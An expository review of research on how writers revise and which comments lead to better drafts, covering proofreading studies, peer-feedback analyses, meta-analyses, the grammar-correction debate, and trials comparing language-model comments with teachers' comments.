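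Another experiment separated diagnosis from rewriting. Sixth- and twelfth-graders read essays and marked problems in green if they knew exactly what was wrong and in red if they were unsure. They then chose from thirteen diagnostic cards, with comments such as "Hard to tell what the main point is", and applied them to the whole essay or to a paragraph or sentence. Finally, they suggested changes. Becker concludes that this kind of support improves students' diagnosis, but because the students did not make the changes, the experiment could not show whether better diagnosis would have produced better essays.

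Another experiment tested cards meant to help students plan. Whenever students paused, they received a card that encouraged them either to develop their ideas or to reconsider what they had already decided. The students reflected more, especially when an experimenter chose the cards, but again their writing didn't improve. It seems easier to get young writers to follow the steps of expert revision than to get them to write as well as experts.

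In other experiments with planted errors, children were better at making repairs. They could usually fix a problem once they had identified it, but they tended to overestimate how well they and other readers understood a text, and so failed to find the places that needed work. The results may differ because of the texts used. When a researcher damages a good passage, finding the damage often makes the repair obvious, but a child's own weak sentence may never have had a good version to restore.

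### Faults in one's own text

Bereiter and Scardamalia thought that most writers, when they reread, follow the version in their heads and not the words on the page. If so, knowing what they meant could keep writers from noticing that they wrote something else, even though it should make it easier for them than for anyone else to check the text against their intention.

People tend to remember information better when they have produced it themselves. Burgoyne, Saba-Sadiya and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading*, suggest that this may make it harder for writers to detect mistakes in their own work.

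Two psychologists tested the idea in 1993. Students spent thirty minutes writing an essay about student life, took a twenty-minute break, and then proofread an essay for errors such as "student like" in place of "student life". Some read their own essay, some read another student's essay for the first time, and some read another student's essay after studying a correct version of it. Students found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. But those who had studied another student's essay beforehand found more errors than those reading one for the first time.

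The second result rules out the simple explanation that familiarity makes people careless. Knowing roughly what a text should say seems to help a reader notice a wrong word. Only the much closer familiarity of having just written the text made wrong words harder to notice. The researchers repeated the experiment with two weeks between writing and proofreading, and concluded that extreme familiarity was probably to blame, not any special property of knowledge that people generate themselves. This gives some support to the old advice to put a draft away before revising it, though a study of wrong words can't show how long a writer would need to wait before noticing a weak argument.

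With children, the disadvantage looks fairly small. In *Children's Revision of Textual Flaws*, Edmunds, Wigmore and colleagues (1997) first asked pupils to revise passages presented as submissions to a class newspaper. The researchers had planted both surface errors and errors of meaning. Second-graders revised a third of the errors, and fourth- and fifth-graders about three-quarters. Errors of meaning were not especially hard for the children to detect and revise, which goes against the idea that children can deal only with spelling and punctuation.

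In a second study, fifth-graders wrote stories for a classroom anthology and revised both their own errors and planted ones. They revised somewhat fewer of their own, but Edmunds and colleagues describe both rates as relatively high. The children who wrote better stories revised more errors, particularly the planted ones.

Some of this difference may arise because children don't know the rule, not because they are blind to their own errors. A child who believes a spelling is correct will leave it alone in anyone's text, whereas researchers who plant errors usually choose ones they expect children of that age to recognise. The 1993 experiment is more informative because it compared similar slips in both kinds of essay, and competent adult writers know that "student like" is wrong as soon as they see it.

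None of these experiments included texts with missing information, which is probably the fault writers are most likely to overlook in their own work. An author who knows why the council can afford Sunday opening may not notice that the paragraph never explains it. Another reader has only the text to go on, so they might notice the gap.

### Too much to hold in mind, or too little knowledge?

Becker's account of rewriting is part of a broader explanation of why inexperienced writers mostly revise wording and grammar. After the psychologist Alan Baddeley published a model of working memory in 1986, writing researchers increasingly attributed this pattern to the limits of working memory. Writers who have to think hard about grammar and word choice have little capacity left for the argument. Experts do much of this work automatically, so they can also attend to structure and readers.

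Roussey, Piolat and Guercin (1990), in *Revising Strategies for Different Text Types*, looked for signs of overload in the order of people's corrections. Someone who can attend to wording and structure together should be able to fix problems as they appear, in a single pass, while someone who can't should need a separate pass for each.

Their 48 ten-year-olds and 48 adults worked on very short texts about dolphins, each made up of eight statements. Some texts were stories and others were descriptions. Each contained three errors within statements, such as a noun in the wrong place, and three errors in how the statements fitted together, such as one that was out of order. The participants made corrections by moving words or whole statements around a screen with an optical pen, and the computer recorded every move. Roussey and colleagues then measured how far each result was from the correct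 text:

| | Story | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adults, more expert | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Adults, less expert | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Children, more expert | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Children, less expert | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Among the more expert adults who came close to a score of zero, which would mean restoring the text completely, seven out of ten corrected the story in a single pass, but only two out of twelve did so with the description. Those who needed separate passes for the description mostly corrected the individual statements first and then their arrangement. None of the eleven successful children in the more expert group corrected the story in a single pass.

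This is roughly what the overload explanation predicts if descriptions are harder to keep in mind than stories. However, 24 of the 52 people who successfully restored their texts followed no order that the researchers could match to a strategy. Only two adults dealt with the arrangement first, although teachers often advise students to do so. Starting with the small errors wastes little work when the text is eight statements on a screen, but a writer who polishes every sentence of a ten-page essay before reordering it may delete much of the polished text.

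The table also shows that knowledge matters. The more expert children were almost as good as the expert adults at repairing the story but far worse at repairing the description. There is no obvious reason why the children given stories would have had better memories than those given descriptions. Roussey and colleagues attribute the difference to the children's better knowledge of how stories are organised.

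The memory explanation could also account for experts' advantage, since a familiar kind of text plausibly takes up less working memory. Denis Alamargot and Lucile Chanquoy made a similar point in their review of writing models, arguing that knowing the subject leaves more capacity for other work. Both explanations therefore predict the same advantage for experts, so comparing experts with novices can't show which is right. However, Alamargot and Chanquoy also suggested that concentrating on memory capacity might be too restrictive.

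A more informative test would change the load on a writer's memory without changing what the writer knows. Scardamalia and Bereiter's routine came close. It was meant to free the children's attention, and most of them did find writing easier, but their texts usually got no better. That counts against the idea that overload alone held them back, but it is not decisive, because choosing among eleven evaluations and explaining each choice to an adult also takes effort and may have used up the attention that the routine saved.

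By the mid-1990s, researchers had clear findings on every part of the 1986 model, which had been updated to include the limits of working memory. But they had not studied any part fully and had hardly examined how the parts interact. The overload explanation depends on such an interaction, so it has less support than its popularity suggests. Working memory probably limits how much a writer can handle in one pass, but the evidence that this is the main reason novices leave large faults alone is much weaker.

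The distinction matters for machines because a language model has the whole draft in its prompt and doesn't need to remember the opening paragraph as a person does. If people neglected large faults mainly because they had too much to keep in mind, we might expect a model to do much better. But being able to keep more of the text in mind does little for a reviser who can't recognise a fault or doesn't know how to repair it. That reviser needs someone else to point out the problem and perhaps explain how to fix it.

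## Which comments lead to better drafts

A writer can act on a comment without improving the draft, and can improve the draft without learning anything that carries over to the next piece of writing. A student may do exactly what a teacher asks and make the essay worse, or correct every misspelling a classmate marks and misspell the same words a week later. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to compare drafts to see what changed, judge whether the changes helped, and set a new writing task to see what the writer learned. A model in a critique-and-revise loop can act on a comment and improve a draft, but it learns nothing lasting unless a developer later trains it on the result.

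### Comments that ask for two things at once

*Responding to Student Writing* (Sommers, 1982) reports a year-long study of the comments that 35 teachers at New York University and the University of Oklahoma wrote on first and second drafts. Sommers and two colleagues also had all the teachers comment on the same three student essays, and interviewed some of the teachers and their students.

One of the drafts had a paragraph about why the Super Bowl is so popular. The teacher corrected and tightened its sentences between the lines, and in the margin asked the student to expand the paragraph and make it more interesting, which would have taken more research. The corrections imply that the paragraph is nearly finished, while the note in the margin implies that the student hasn't yet worked out what it should say. A student who takes the note seriously will probably discard some of the sentences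 the teacher has just corrected. Nothing on the page showed which request mattered more. Another teacher told a student, in a single sentence, to check the commas and semicolons and "think more about what you are thinking about".

Sommers also objected that most comments were so general that a teacher could have written them on any essay. Her example is a paragraph in favour of nuclear power, whose author argued both that nuclear energy was the least bad option and that it was quite safe, although each argument casts doubt on the other. The teacher didn't mention this conflict and instead recommended the standard five-paragraph layout. Students told the researchers that instructions such as "choose precise language" turned revision into a guessing game, because they first had to work out which passage the teacher meant.

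According to Sommers, students often followed every comment and produced a draft little better than the first, or worse. Some took a comment too literally. Others followed advice that was wrong for their essay, such as an instruction to condense a passage that needed developing. Students also avoided changing anything the teacher hadn't marked, even when they sensed it needed work.

She recommended that comments on early drafts address gaps in logic and missing information, and that corrections wait until the sentences are likely to stay in the draft. Similarly, the expert revisers in Flower and Hayes's study of the coach's letter stopped looking for small faults after finding a large one.

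Sommers does not report how often drafts got worse, and gives no ratings of them. Rutz, in *Recovering the Conversation*, agrees with Sommers's later judgement that her essay suffers from the absence of "real" students. The essay concentrates on the written comments and leaves out what teachers and students had said in class. A phrase like "be specific" may have referred to a whole lesson. In the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Responding to Student Writing and Writers*, Sommers says that students make better use of comments that recall the language of their classes and suggest specific strategies.

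Newer research gives some support to her claim that comments can displace a writer's own plans. *The relationship between peer feedback features and revision sources* separates changes that classmates prompted from changes that students thought of themselves. Students who accepted more of their classmates' comments tended to make more prompted changes and fewer of their own. Both kinds predicted better writing, so a student who only works through a list of comments may miss useful changes. But the analysis is correlational, and students with few ideas of their own may rely more on other people's.

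### What makes a writer act

Sommers thought good comments were specific, but a comment can be specific by giving a location, a reason or a remedy. Nelson and Schunn (2009) tried to measure these separately in *The nature of feedback*. They studied an introductory American history course at the University of Pittsburgh, where students wrote essays of six to eight pages and received anonymous reviews from about six classmates. The classmates also set the grade, so writers had a reason to take their comments seriously.

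Nelson and Schunn chose 24 papers, after excluding the best first drafts, and divided the reviews into 1,073 separate comments. They coded each comment for its features and compared the two drafts to see whether the writer had acted on it. They also used the writers' remarks about their reviews to judge whether a writer had understood each problem. These were the results for four of the features:

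| Feature | Problem understood, with and without it (%) | Acted on, with and without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the paper | 100 and 84 | 39 and 38 |
| Location of the problem | 83 and 59 | 55 and 54 |
| Proposed solution | 82 and 68 | 58 and 48 |
| Explanation of the problem | 62 and 79 | 52 and 55 |

Of the ten comment features tested, only proposing a solution had a statistically significant link to whether writers acted on the comment. With ten tests at the usual threshold, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would appear significant by chance, so this result needs support from other studies. Neither praise nor softening a criticism with a compliment made a difference.

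Understanding seemed to matter more than any single feature. Writers acted on 69 per cent of comments when they understood the problem and 46 per cent when they misunderstood it. Nelson and Schunn therefore proposed that features such as location work indirectly, by helping the writer see what is wrong. This would also explain why location had so little visible effect on action. If giving a location raises understanding by 24 percentage points, and understanding raises action by 23, then giving a location should raise action by only five or six points, which a study of this size could easily miss.

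The evidence for this chain is thin. Many students never wrote the remarks, so the comparison of 69 with 46 per cent is based on 105 comments, only 24 of which the students had misunderstood. They were also supposed to write their remarks after handing in the second draft, so a student who had ignored a comment might have excused this by saying that it made no sense.

Wu and Schunn repeated the exercise in *From feedback to revisions* (2020), with 185 American high school students and far more data, including students' remarks on 1,550 comments that described problems. The odds that a student would act on a comment were 3.8 times as high if the student understood the problem. For example, if students acted on half of the comments they misunderstood, they would act on about 79 per cent of the ones they understood. The equivalent odds ratio in the 2009 data is about 2.6.

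Students were also more likely to act on a comment when they agreed with its proposed solution, with odds 4.4 times as high. Nelson and Schunn had seen a difference in the same direction but had too few comments to distinguish it from chance. Some of this association comes from the method itself. One of Wu and Schunn's examples of agreement is a student's promise to "elaborate more", and students who announce a change are naturally more likely to make it.

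The two studies had conflicting results on explanations. In the history course, writers were less likely to understand a problem when the comment explained it. In the high schools, an explanation roughly doubled the odds that writers acted on a comment, even after Wu and Schunn controlled for writers' understanding and agreement. Nelson and Schunn suspected that their students, who were new to historical writing, explained things badly. Wu and Schunn had expected explanations to help when reviewers had good criteria to work from. The history students may also have explained mainly the difficult problems, which writers would have struggled to understand anyway.

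Wu and Schunn found that hedging a comment made students less likely to act on it. A classmate who writes "maybe you could add a little more evidence" is being polite, but the student who receives the comment may take the "maybe" as permission to leave the passage alone. Students who had received many favourable comments, or high marks for the first draft, also acted on less of the criticism.

### From acting to improving

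Patchan, Schunn and Correnti (2016) coded over 7,500 comments on papers by 189 students for whether the writer acted on the comment and whether the change improved the paper. Some features of the comments had opposite effects on the two outcomes. Students were more likely to act on a comment that gave a specific location, but the resulting changes were less likely to improve the paper. They were less likely to act on comments about larger matters of prose, such as clarity and transitions, but more likely to improve the paper when they did. Changes made in response to comments on substance were also more likely to improve the paper.

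One plausible reason is that faults with an exact location tend to be small. A reviewer can point to a clumsy sentence in the third paragraph, but not to a single place where an argument fails to address the obvious objection. Fixing the clumsy sentence takes a minute and hardly improves the paper as a whole.

Proposed solutions made action less likely here, which contradicts the one significant result from 2009. Wu and Schunn note that most studies of classmates' comments have counted "add more evidence" and "add this piece of evidence" as the same thing. Writers have to find evidence for the first but can paste in what the second supplies, so studies with different mixes of the two could get different results. There is currently no good basis for telling reviewers that proposing a solution will make writers more likely to respond.

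Patchan and Schunn (2016) give the rates from the same larger project in *Understanding the Effects of Receiving Peer Feedback for Text Revision*. Introductory psychology students at a large American university wrote three pages on whether a news website had reported a psychological study accurately, and each then received comments from about four classmates. Two experienced writing teachers compared the drafts.

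| Level of the criticism | Acted on (%) | Changes that improved the paper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High (content, argument, clarity, transitions) | 32 | 25 |
| Low (wording, grammar) | 41 | about 1 |

Multiplying the figures in the top row shows that about eight in every hundred high-level criticisms led to an improvement. The average student received 40 comments, including praise, which led to slightly less than one improvement. Even this may be an overestimate, because two classmates who made the same point could both get credit for a single change.

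The bottom row reflects how the teachers judged improvement. Their standards were based on flow, argument and insight, so correcting a comma could hardly count as an improvement. A reader who dislikes misplaced commas would have given the corrections more credit. Still, the students acted somewhat more often on the comments that did least for the paper's argument.

Comments on large faults can still be worth making. Nelson and Schunn cite a 2002 study of third-graders, who made local changes when they received local comments and global changes when they received global ones. Children of that age would rarely find a global problem unaided, but they could respond once somebody else had found it. However, their compositions were typically a paragraph long, and a college student rebuilding an eight-page argument faces a harder job.

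### One expert, one classmate or several

RayS summarises a 2010 experiment by Kwangsu Cho and Charles MacArthur, who gave 28 college students comments from one expert, one classmate or several classmates. Students reviewed by the expert made more revisions than those reviewed by one classmate. But students reviewed by several classmates made the most complex revisions, and they also received the most comments. Comments that didn't prescribe a particular change led to the most complex revisions, and complex revisions were associated with improvements in quality.

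The experiment had only 28 students in three groups, or about nine in each. It also can't separate the effect of several points of view from the effect of more comments. The result does agree with an earlier one by Cho and Schunn, whose *You Write Better When You Get Feedback From Multiple Peers* reported an advantage for several classmates over one expert.

Several reviewers can also make the same comment. *New research from Dr. Schunn*, published by Peerceptiv, a company that sells peer-review software, describes an analysis of almost 2,000 comments to 107 secondary students. The students were more likely to act on higher-quality comments and on comments that more than one classmate had made. A writer can easily dismiss a complaint about a confusing paragraph as one reader's carelessness, but this is harder when three readers make it. Repeated comments may also simply be about the faults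 that are easiest to see, including for the writer.

Patchan and Schunn tested students' common worry that weaker classmates can't help them by randomly assigning students to receive comments from either stronger or weaker writers. The reviewers' ability made no significant difference for the stronger students. The weaker students acted on 38 per cent of the high-level criticisms from weaker reviewers and 27 per cent of those from stronger ones. The changes they made in response to weaker reviewers were also more likely to improve their papers (30 per cent against 20). Patchan and Schunn suggest that the stronger reviewers may have described problems in a way that the weaker students couldn't use.

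By contrast, an earlier, smaller study by Patchan, Hawk and Schunn found that weaker writers acted on a higher percentage of the comments they received from stronger reviewers. The courses and assignments also differed between the studies, so it would be premature to organise a class around either result. How much criticism writers act on seems to depend much more on the writer than on the reviewer. In the 2016 data, differences between writers accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation, and differences between reviewers for only 5 per cent.

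### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, usually in standard deviations because the experiments may use different scales. With an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, the average student who received feedback would score higher than about 69 per cent of those who didn't.

In 2015, Steve Graham, Michael Hebert and Karen Harris published a meta-analysis of feedback on writing in grades one to eight. Feedback from adults improved the quality of pupils' writing by 0.87 standard deviations, self-assessment by 0.62, feedback from classmates by 0.58 and feedback from computers by 0.38. These figures come from different experiments with different pupils and tasks, so they are not a reliable ranking. An experiment where a teacher and a computer comment on the same drafts would be a much better test of which is more useful.

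The results for classmates' comments vary widely. Bart Huisman and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of academic writing in higher education and found that students who took part in peer feedback had an advantage of 0.91 over those who had none and 0.33 over those who assessed their own work. A 2020 meta-analysis by Hongli Li and colleagues, which included subjects other than writing, found an overall benefit of only 0.29 for peer assessment. Yang and Schunn (2026) consider the average benefit well established but note very large differences between studies, courses, assignments and types of comment. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether peer review will help a particular class.

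Feedback can improve performance on average and still make it worse in many cases. In 1996, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled 607 comparisons of people who had received feedback on a task with people who hadn't. Most of the tasks had nothing to do with writing. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but in more than a third of the comparisons, the people who received it did worse.

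Chance alone can produce a negative result in a small experiment, even when the feedback helps. The comparisons averaged about 39 observations each. If feedback always had a true benefit of 0.41, about one in ten comparisons of that size would come out negative. Kluger and DeNisi found more than three times that rate, so a good deal of the feedback probably did lower performance.

Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback works less well the more it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. A pupil who reads "you are a careless writer" may think about being careless instead of about the draft. Praise has the same drawback, and Nelson and Schunn cite Kluger and DeNisi's estimate of its effect, which was only 0.09. The teachers Sommers studied distracted students in a different way. Their comments led students to concentrate on what the teacher wanted and lose track of what they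 themselves had meant to say.

Benedikt Wisniewski, Klaus Zierer and John Hattie (2020) updated the estimates for feedback in education using 435 studies. The average effect was 0.48, and 17 per cent of the effects were negative. Feedback that gave students a lot of information about the task and how to approach it had an effect of 0.99, compared with 0.24 for simple reward or punishment. As in the studies of individual comments, information helped more than approval. But these averages can't show whether a comment on a particular essay should locate a problem, explain it or suggest a remedy.

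### Learning, and the quarrel over grammar correction

Most research on peer review measures only the revised draft. Wu and Schunn (2021), in *The Effects of Providing and Receiving Peer Feedback on Writing Performance*, found only a few earlier studies that tested whether students later wrote better first drafts. Some had unusual designs; in one, students who received comments used them to revise other people's writing instead of their own.

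Wu and Schunn followed high school students in an advanced English course from one essay to the next. Students who made more revisions to the first essay improved more by the second. Students who received more comments made more revisions, as did students who gave more comments. Giving comments was also directly related to improvement, apart from its link with revising.

This finding need not conflict with the studies in which the amount of revision poorly predicted draft quality, because practice can build skill even when it does little for the current text. However, Wu and Schunn's evidence is correlational, and conscientious students probably write more comments, revise more and improve faster for reasons unrelated to peer review.

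A long dispute about teaching English as a second language centres on the difference between a better draft and a better writer. In 1996, John Truscott argued that teachers should stop correcting grammar in their students' writing. In the experiments he reviewed, students whose teachers corrected their grammar became no more accurate than students whose teachers didn't. He thought this was because people acquire a language gradually, in an order that teachers can't easily change, so a correction often comes before the student can use it. Correction also takes up teachers' time, and students may learn to write short, simple sentences to avoid mistakes.

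Dana Ferris replied in 1999 that it was much too early to give up on correction. She argued that Truscott had lumped together good and bad correction, and very different kinds of error. A student can learn a rule for when to add "-ed" to a verb, but no general rule explains why we say "interested in" and "good at". Ferris thought that clear, selective correction of errors that break a learnable rule could help at least some students, although she accepted that the evidence was incomplete. Students also want correction, and she worried that they would lose confidence in a teacher who withheld it.

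Correction helps students remove errors from the draft they are revising. Truscott and Angela Yi-ping Hsu (2008) tested whether students also learn from it. They had 47 graduate students who were learning English write a story and revise it in the next class. Half of the students revised with their errors underlined, and they removed more of them than the other half did. A week later all the students wrote a new story, and the two groups' error rates had changed by almost exactly the same amount since the first story.

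Defenders of correction can fairly object that one round of underlining is very little correction. John Bitchener, Stuart Young and Denise Cameron (2005) studied 53 adult migrants in New Zealand for twelve weeks, some of whom received written corrections together with five-minute conferences. In new pieces of writing, those students became more accurate with the simple past tense and with "the", but not with prepositions, which roughly fits Ferris's distinction. But when Bitchener and colleagues combined the three kinds of error, they found no overall effect, as Truscott would have expected.

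Each side can also point to a meta-analysis. Truscott (2007) concluded that correction probably has a small harmful effect on students' ability to write accurately, and that any benefit must be very small. EunYoung Kang and Zhaohong Han (2015) pooled 21 studies and found a benefit, with an effect size of 0.54. Much of the newer evidence comes from experiments in which researchers correct one or two rules, such as the choice between "a" and "the", and then test those same rules. Correction probably can teach a narrow rule to a student who is ready for it. There is much weaker evidence that ordinary marking, which corrects every kind of error at once, makes students' writing more accurate in general.

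Even if Ferris is entirely right that students learn grammar from corrections, Sommers's complaint would still stand. A student may learn the past tense from corrections on a first draft and still conclude from them that the argument was fine.

### One paragraph and four comments

Suppose that a student has written this invented paragraph:

> The town library should open on Sundays. Saturday visits have doubled since 2019, when the library stopped opening in the evenings. This shows that familes want more time there at the weekend. An extra shift would cost about £9,000 a year.

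There is a spelling mistake in the third sentence, but the serious fault is in the reasoning. Many of the new Saturday visitors may be people who used to come after work. If so, the figures support reopening in the evenings at least as well as they support opening on Sundays. A reviewer might write any of these comments:

| Kind of comment | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Vague | Think harder about your argument. |
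| Corrective | "Familes" should be "families". |
| Located | The third sentence doesn't follow from the second. |
| Explained | The third sentence doesn't follow from the second. The extra Saturday visitors may be people who used to come after work, and they might prefer to have the evenings back. |

Researchers often have to leave comments like the vague one out of their counts because they can't tell whether a writer has acted on them. Sommers's interviews suggest that the student would start guessing and might add a sentence about how much children enjoy libraries. A writer who can find the fault alone could do better, as Wallace and Hayes's freshmen did after general instruction in global revision, but the comment doesn't help anyone else.

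The student will probably accept the spelling correction because it is clear, easy and plainly right, but the paragraph will be no more convincing. In Patchan and Schunn's study, students acted on about four in ten low-level criticisms, with almost no effect on the expert-rated quality of their papers. If this is the only comment, the student may also take it as a sign that the reasoning is sound. It is hard to predict from the grammar experiments whether the student will spell "families" correctly next month, because remembering one word is easier than mastering a rule.

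With the located comment, the student at least knows where to look. Nelson and Schunn's results suggest that the student is more likely to understand the problem, and those of Patchan, Schunn and Correnti suggest that the student is more likely to act on the comment. But the student could act on it by changing "This shows" to "This suggests", or by deleting the third sentence, without dealing with the evenings. This may be how a comment with an exact location leads to more changes but fewer improvements.

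Only the explained comment mentions the rival interpretation. Wu and Schunn's 2020 figures suggest that the explanation should make the writer considerably more likely to act, although the history students' experience suggests that a muddled one can leave the writer worse informed. To answer the comment properly, the student has to find out who the Saturday visitors are, argue that Sundays would serve them better than evenings, or recommend evenings instead. The last of these would be a macrostructure change. This comment therefore offers the best chance of a better paragraph, though three-quarters of the high-level changes in Patchan and Schunn's study brought no improvement. The classmate who works out the objection about the evenings may also learn from it, even if the writer ignores it, since Wu and Schunn's 2021 results suggest that giving comments improves a student's own writing.

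## When a machine comments and a student revises

When a model comments on its own draft and then rewrites it, a poor result could come from the comments or the rewriting. Researchers can study the comments separately by giving a machine's comments to a student, who does the revising. They can then compare the machine's comments with a teacher's on the same essay.

### A program that reads both drafts

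Most programs that comment on student writing assess one draft at a time, so students who revise an essay don't find out whether their changes improved it. *eRevise+RF* (Liu, Litman and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also comments on the changes. Students using an earlier version had tried to follow its advice, but their essays often didn't improve in substance.

Students in grades four to eight follow along while a teacher reads an article aloud, for example about a project to fight poverty in a Kenyan village. They write an essay on whether the article convinced them, using evidence from it. The program scans the essay for words close in meaning to those on lists that experts wrote. It counts how many of the article's four main topics (hospitals, malaria, farming and schools) the essay mentions and how many specific details it includes. The program advises students who mention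 two topics or fewer to add more evidence, those who mention enough topics but few details to add detail, and the rest to explain how their evidence supports their argument.

Once a student submits a second draft, the program matches sentences between the two drafts. One classifier separates surface changes from content changes, which alter the meaning. ChatGPT then labels each content change as evidence or reasoning, and another classifier predicts whether the change improved the essay in the way the feedback recommended. The program selects one of ten messages written by experts, which the student receives before writing a third draft. A student who made only surface changes reads that "revising is different from editing" and that writers generally add content.

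Six teachers used the system with 406 students in Pennsylvania and Louisiana in 2024. Students who completed all three drafts made about seven content changes and two surface changes each between the first and second. In the 172 sets of essays about Kenya, human annotators counted an average of 2.2 topics in the first draft, 2.8 in the second, and 2.9 in the third. Specific details rose from 9.0 to 12.0 to 13.6.

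The changes also matched the messages. The 74 students who needed more evidence went from mentioning an average of 1.1 topics to 2.5, while the 87 who needed to explain their evidence stayed at about three. But there were only four topics to mention, so the second group had little room to add more. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come just from revising. The second drafts were also longer, and the counts don't measure whether the reasoning improved.

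The program was good at distinguishing surface changes from content changes, agreeing with the annotators on 94 per cent of 1,525 changes. It was much worse at judging whether a change succeeded. The annotators considered 458 of 1,024 evidence and reasoning changes unsuccessful, and the program labelled 358 of those successful. Liu and colleagues call the classifiers reasonably effective, but the one that judged success agreed with the annotators only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent if it had labelled every change successful.

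The weakness mainly affects students who are working on their explanations, because the other messages depend largely on the evidence counts. Some of these students will have read "Great job!" about an explanation that didn't explain anything. Li, Hong and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in a newer model, GPT-4.1, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Automated Evaluation of Revision Patterns in Young Student Writing*. Its agreement with human coders was moderate for revisions to evidence but only fair for revisions to explanations. Detecting a change in meaning seems much easier for a program than judging whether the change improved the argument.

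### What teachers and models comment on

An early comparison of a chatbot with teachers used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5. Steiss, Tate and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students’ Writing*, collected comments from ChatGPT and from sixteen experienced educators on the same 200 history essays from grades six to twelve. Trained raters scored the comments from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

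| Quality of the comments | Educators | ChatGPT | Educators' lead (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to criteria for the genre | 3.40 | 3.64 | −0.22 |
| Gives clear directions | 3.65 | 3.27 | 0.41 |
| Is accurate | 4.55 | 4.00 | 0.61 |
| Puts the essential things first | 3.92 | 3.09 | 0.82 |
| Has a supportive tone | 4.28 | 4.02 | 0.32 |

The widest gap was in priorities, where a comment scored badly if, for example, it recommended answering a counterargument before the essay had a clear claim. ChatGPT's accuracy score also fell from 4.42 on the weakest group of essays to 3.31 on the strongest.

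One student wrote that the Montgomery bus boycott succeeded because Rosa Parks handed out flyers. The educator suggested checking the source, because Jo Ann Robinson had probably distributed them. ChatGPT had the same sources but recommended explaining what was on Parks's flyers. A student who followed that advice would have written more about a false claim.

Unlike most teachers, the educators received three hours of training, spent 20 to 25 minutes on each essay, and were paid for the work. The raters could often tell which comments came from ChatGPT, which may have affected their scores, particularly for tone.

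Later comparisons have been more favorable to the models. In *Generative AI vs. teachers*, Yu and Xie (2025) had ChatGPT and four teachers comment on 240 pieces by learners of English. Yu and Xie rated ChatGPT's comments on surface errors as comprehensive and accurate, and its comments on meaning as better than the teachers'. In *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026), comments from a model prompted to reason step by step scored higher than teachers' comments. The rubric was based on Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which breaks an argument into parts such as claims and evidence. Comments that cover every part could score well on such a rubric without telling the student which problem matters most.

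Whether models favour local or global matters depends partly on the model. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, compared six models with the teachers of three university writing courses. Three of the models devoted more than half of their comments to requests for more detail, while a small Llama model devoted over 60 per cent to mistakes. In the composition course, the researchers also tracked how the comments changed from draft to draft. These are the shares for the instructor and for Gemini 2 Flash, in per cent:

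| Focus of the comment | Instructor: first, revised, final draft | Gemini: first, revised, final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements of the assignment | 29, 17, 7 | 10, 14, 7 |
| Adding detail | 24, 8, 1 | 53, 65, 48 |
| Mistakes | 11, 24, 3 | 27, 12, 34 |
| Praise | 27, 38, 85 | 0, 0, 0 |

The instructor began with the assignment and the ideas, then commented more on mistakes in the second draft, much as Sommers recommended. Gemini commented less on mistakes in the second draft and more again in the final one, although its prompt included the draft stage and the earlier comments. The comparison covers only one instructor, and the models are well behind current ones, so the figures are better evidence of a possible problem than of how today's models behave.

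A request for detail goes beyond surface criticism, but it usually leads only to a microstructure change. In one paragraph, a student listed the music and television programmes that she and her twin loved. The instructor asked how the details developed one central idea, and who the essay was for. Gemini's comment was that too many sentences began with "I love", and another model's was to add more examples. Each comment had to be about a single paragraph, but the instructor still raised a question about the whole essay. Mah, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sentence-Corrections to Deeper Dialogue*, also found that highly skilled teachers commented at several levels and did more to treat students as writers with choices to make.

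### Whether the drafts get better

Automated comments are much older than chatbots. Graham, Hebert and Harris found that feedback from computers had a benefit of 0.38 standard deviations, but that feedback came from the older programs. As Steiss and colleagues explain, those programs often needed hundreds of essays on the same question before they could assess a new one, and their comments tended to be generic and wordy. Language models can comment on almost any assignment, but the early trials don't show a larger effect on the revised draft.

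Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, gave some students comments from GPT-3.5 and others no comments. The comments improved revisions by 0.19 standard deviations among 459 German tenth-graders, according to a summary in *Democratizing Writing Support with AI* (Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci, 2026). That paper also describes a 2025 trial by Noble Lo and colleagues with 1,102 university students in Hong Kong, where essays improved more with ChatGPT's comments than without any. This effect was also fairly small (a correlation of 0.21). These results don't show that models are worse than the older programs, because the students, tasks and measures all differed.

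*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-drafted comments with comments that teaching assistants wrote unaided, a harder test than comparing them with no comments. The study took place in an introductory economics course with 354 students. For each point on the instructors' rubric, a model judged whether the essay covered it and drafted a comment, which a teaching assistant could accept, edit or reject. Students received these comments on one of two assignments and the assistants' unaided comments on the other.

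The average essay went from covering 47 per cent of the rubric to 69 per cent with the model's help, and from 50 to 67 per cent without it. After adjusting for the first drafts and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated the advantage of the model's help at 0.50 standard deviations, or about two more rubric points per essay.

The rubric covered economics, such as whether the essay explained that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax, so smoother sentences alone couldn't have produced this gain. However, a student could earn many of the points by adding a sentence or two, and the score didn't measure whether the essay was still coherent.

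The trial also can't show that the model's comments were individually better, because assistants with suggestions sent more comments per essay than those without: about 11 versus 7 on the first assignment, and 15 versus 8 on the second. GPT-4o scored the drafts using the same rubric and procedure as the system that suggested the comments, which could favour essays that followed the suggestions. When an expert checked 60 essays by hand, GPT-4o's judgements were right about 85 per cent of the time, so the result is probably not just an effect of the scoring. The suggestions saved the assistants no time, and students did no better on a later test of the economics.

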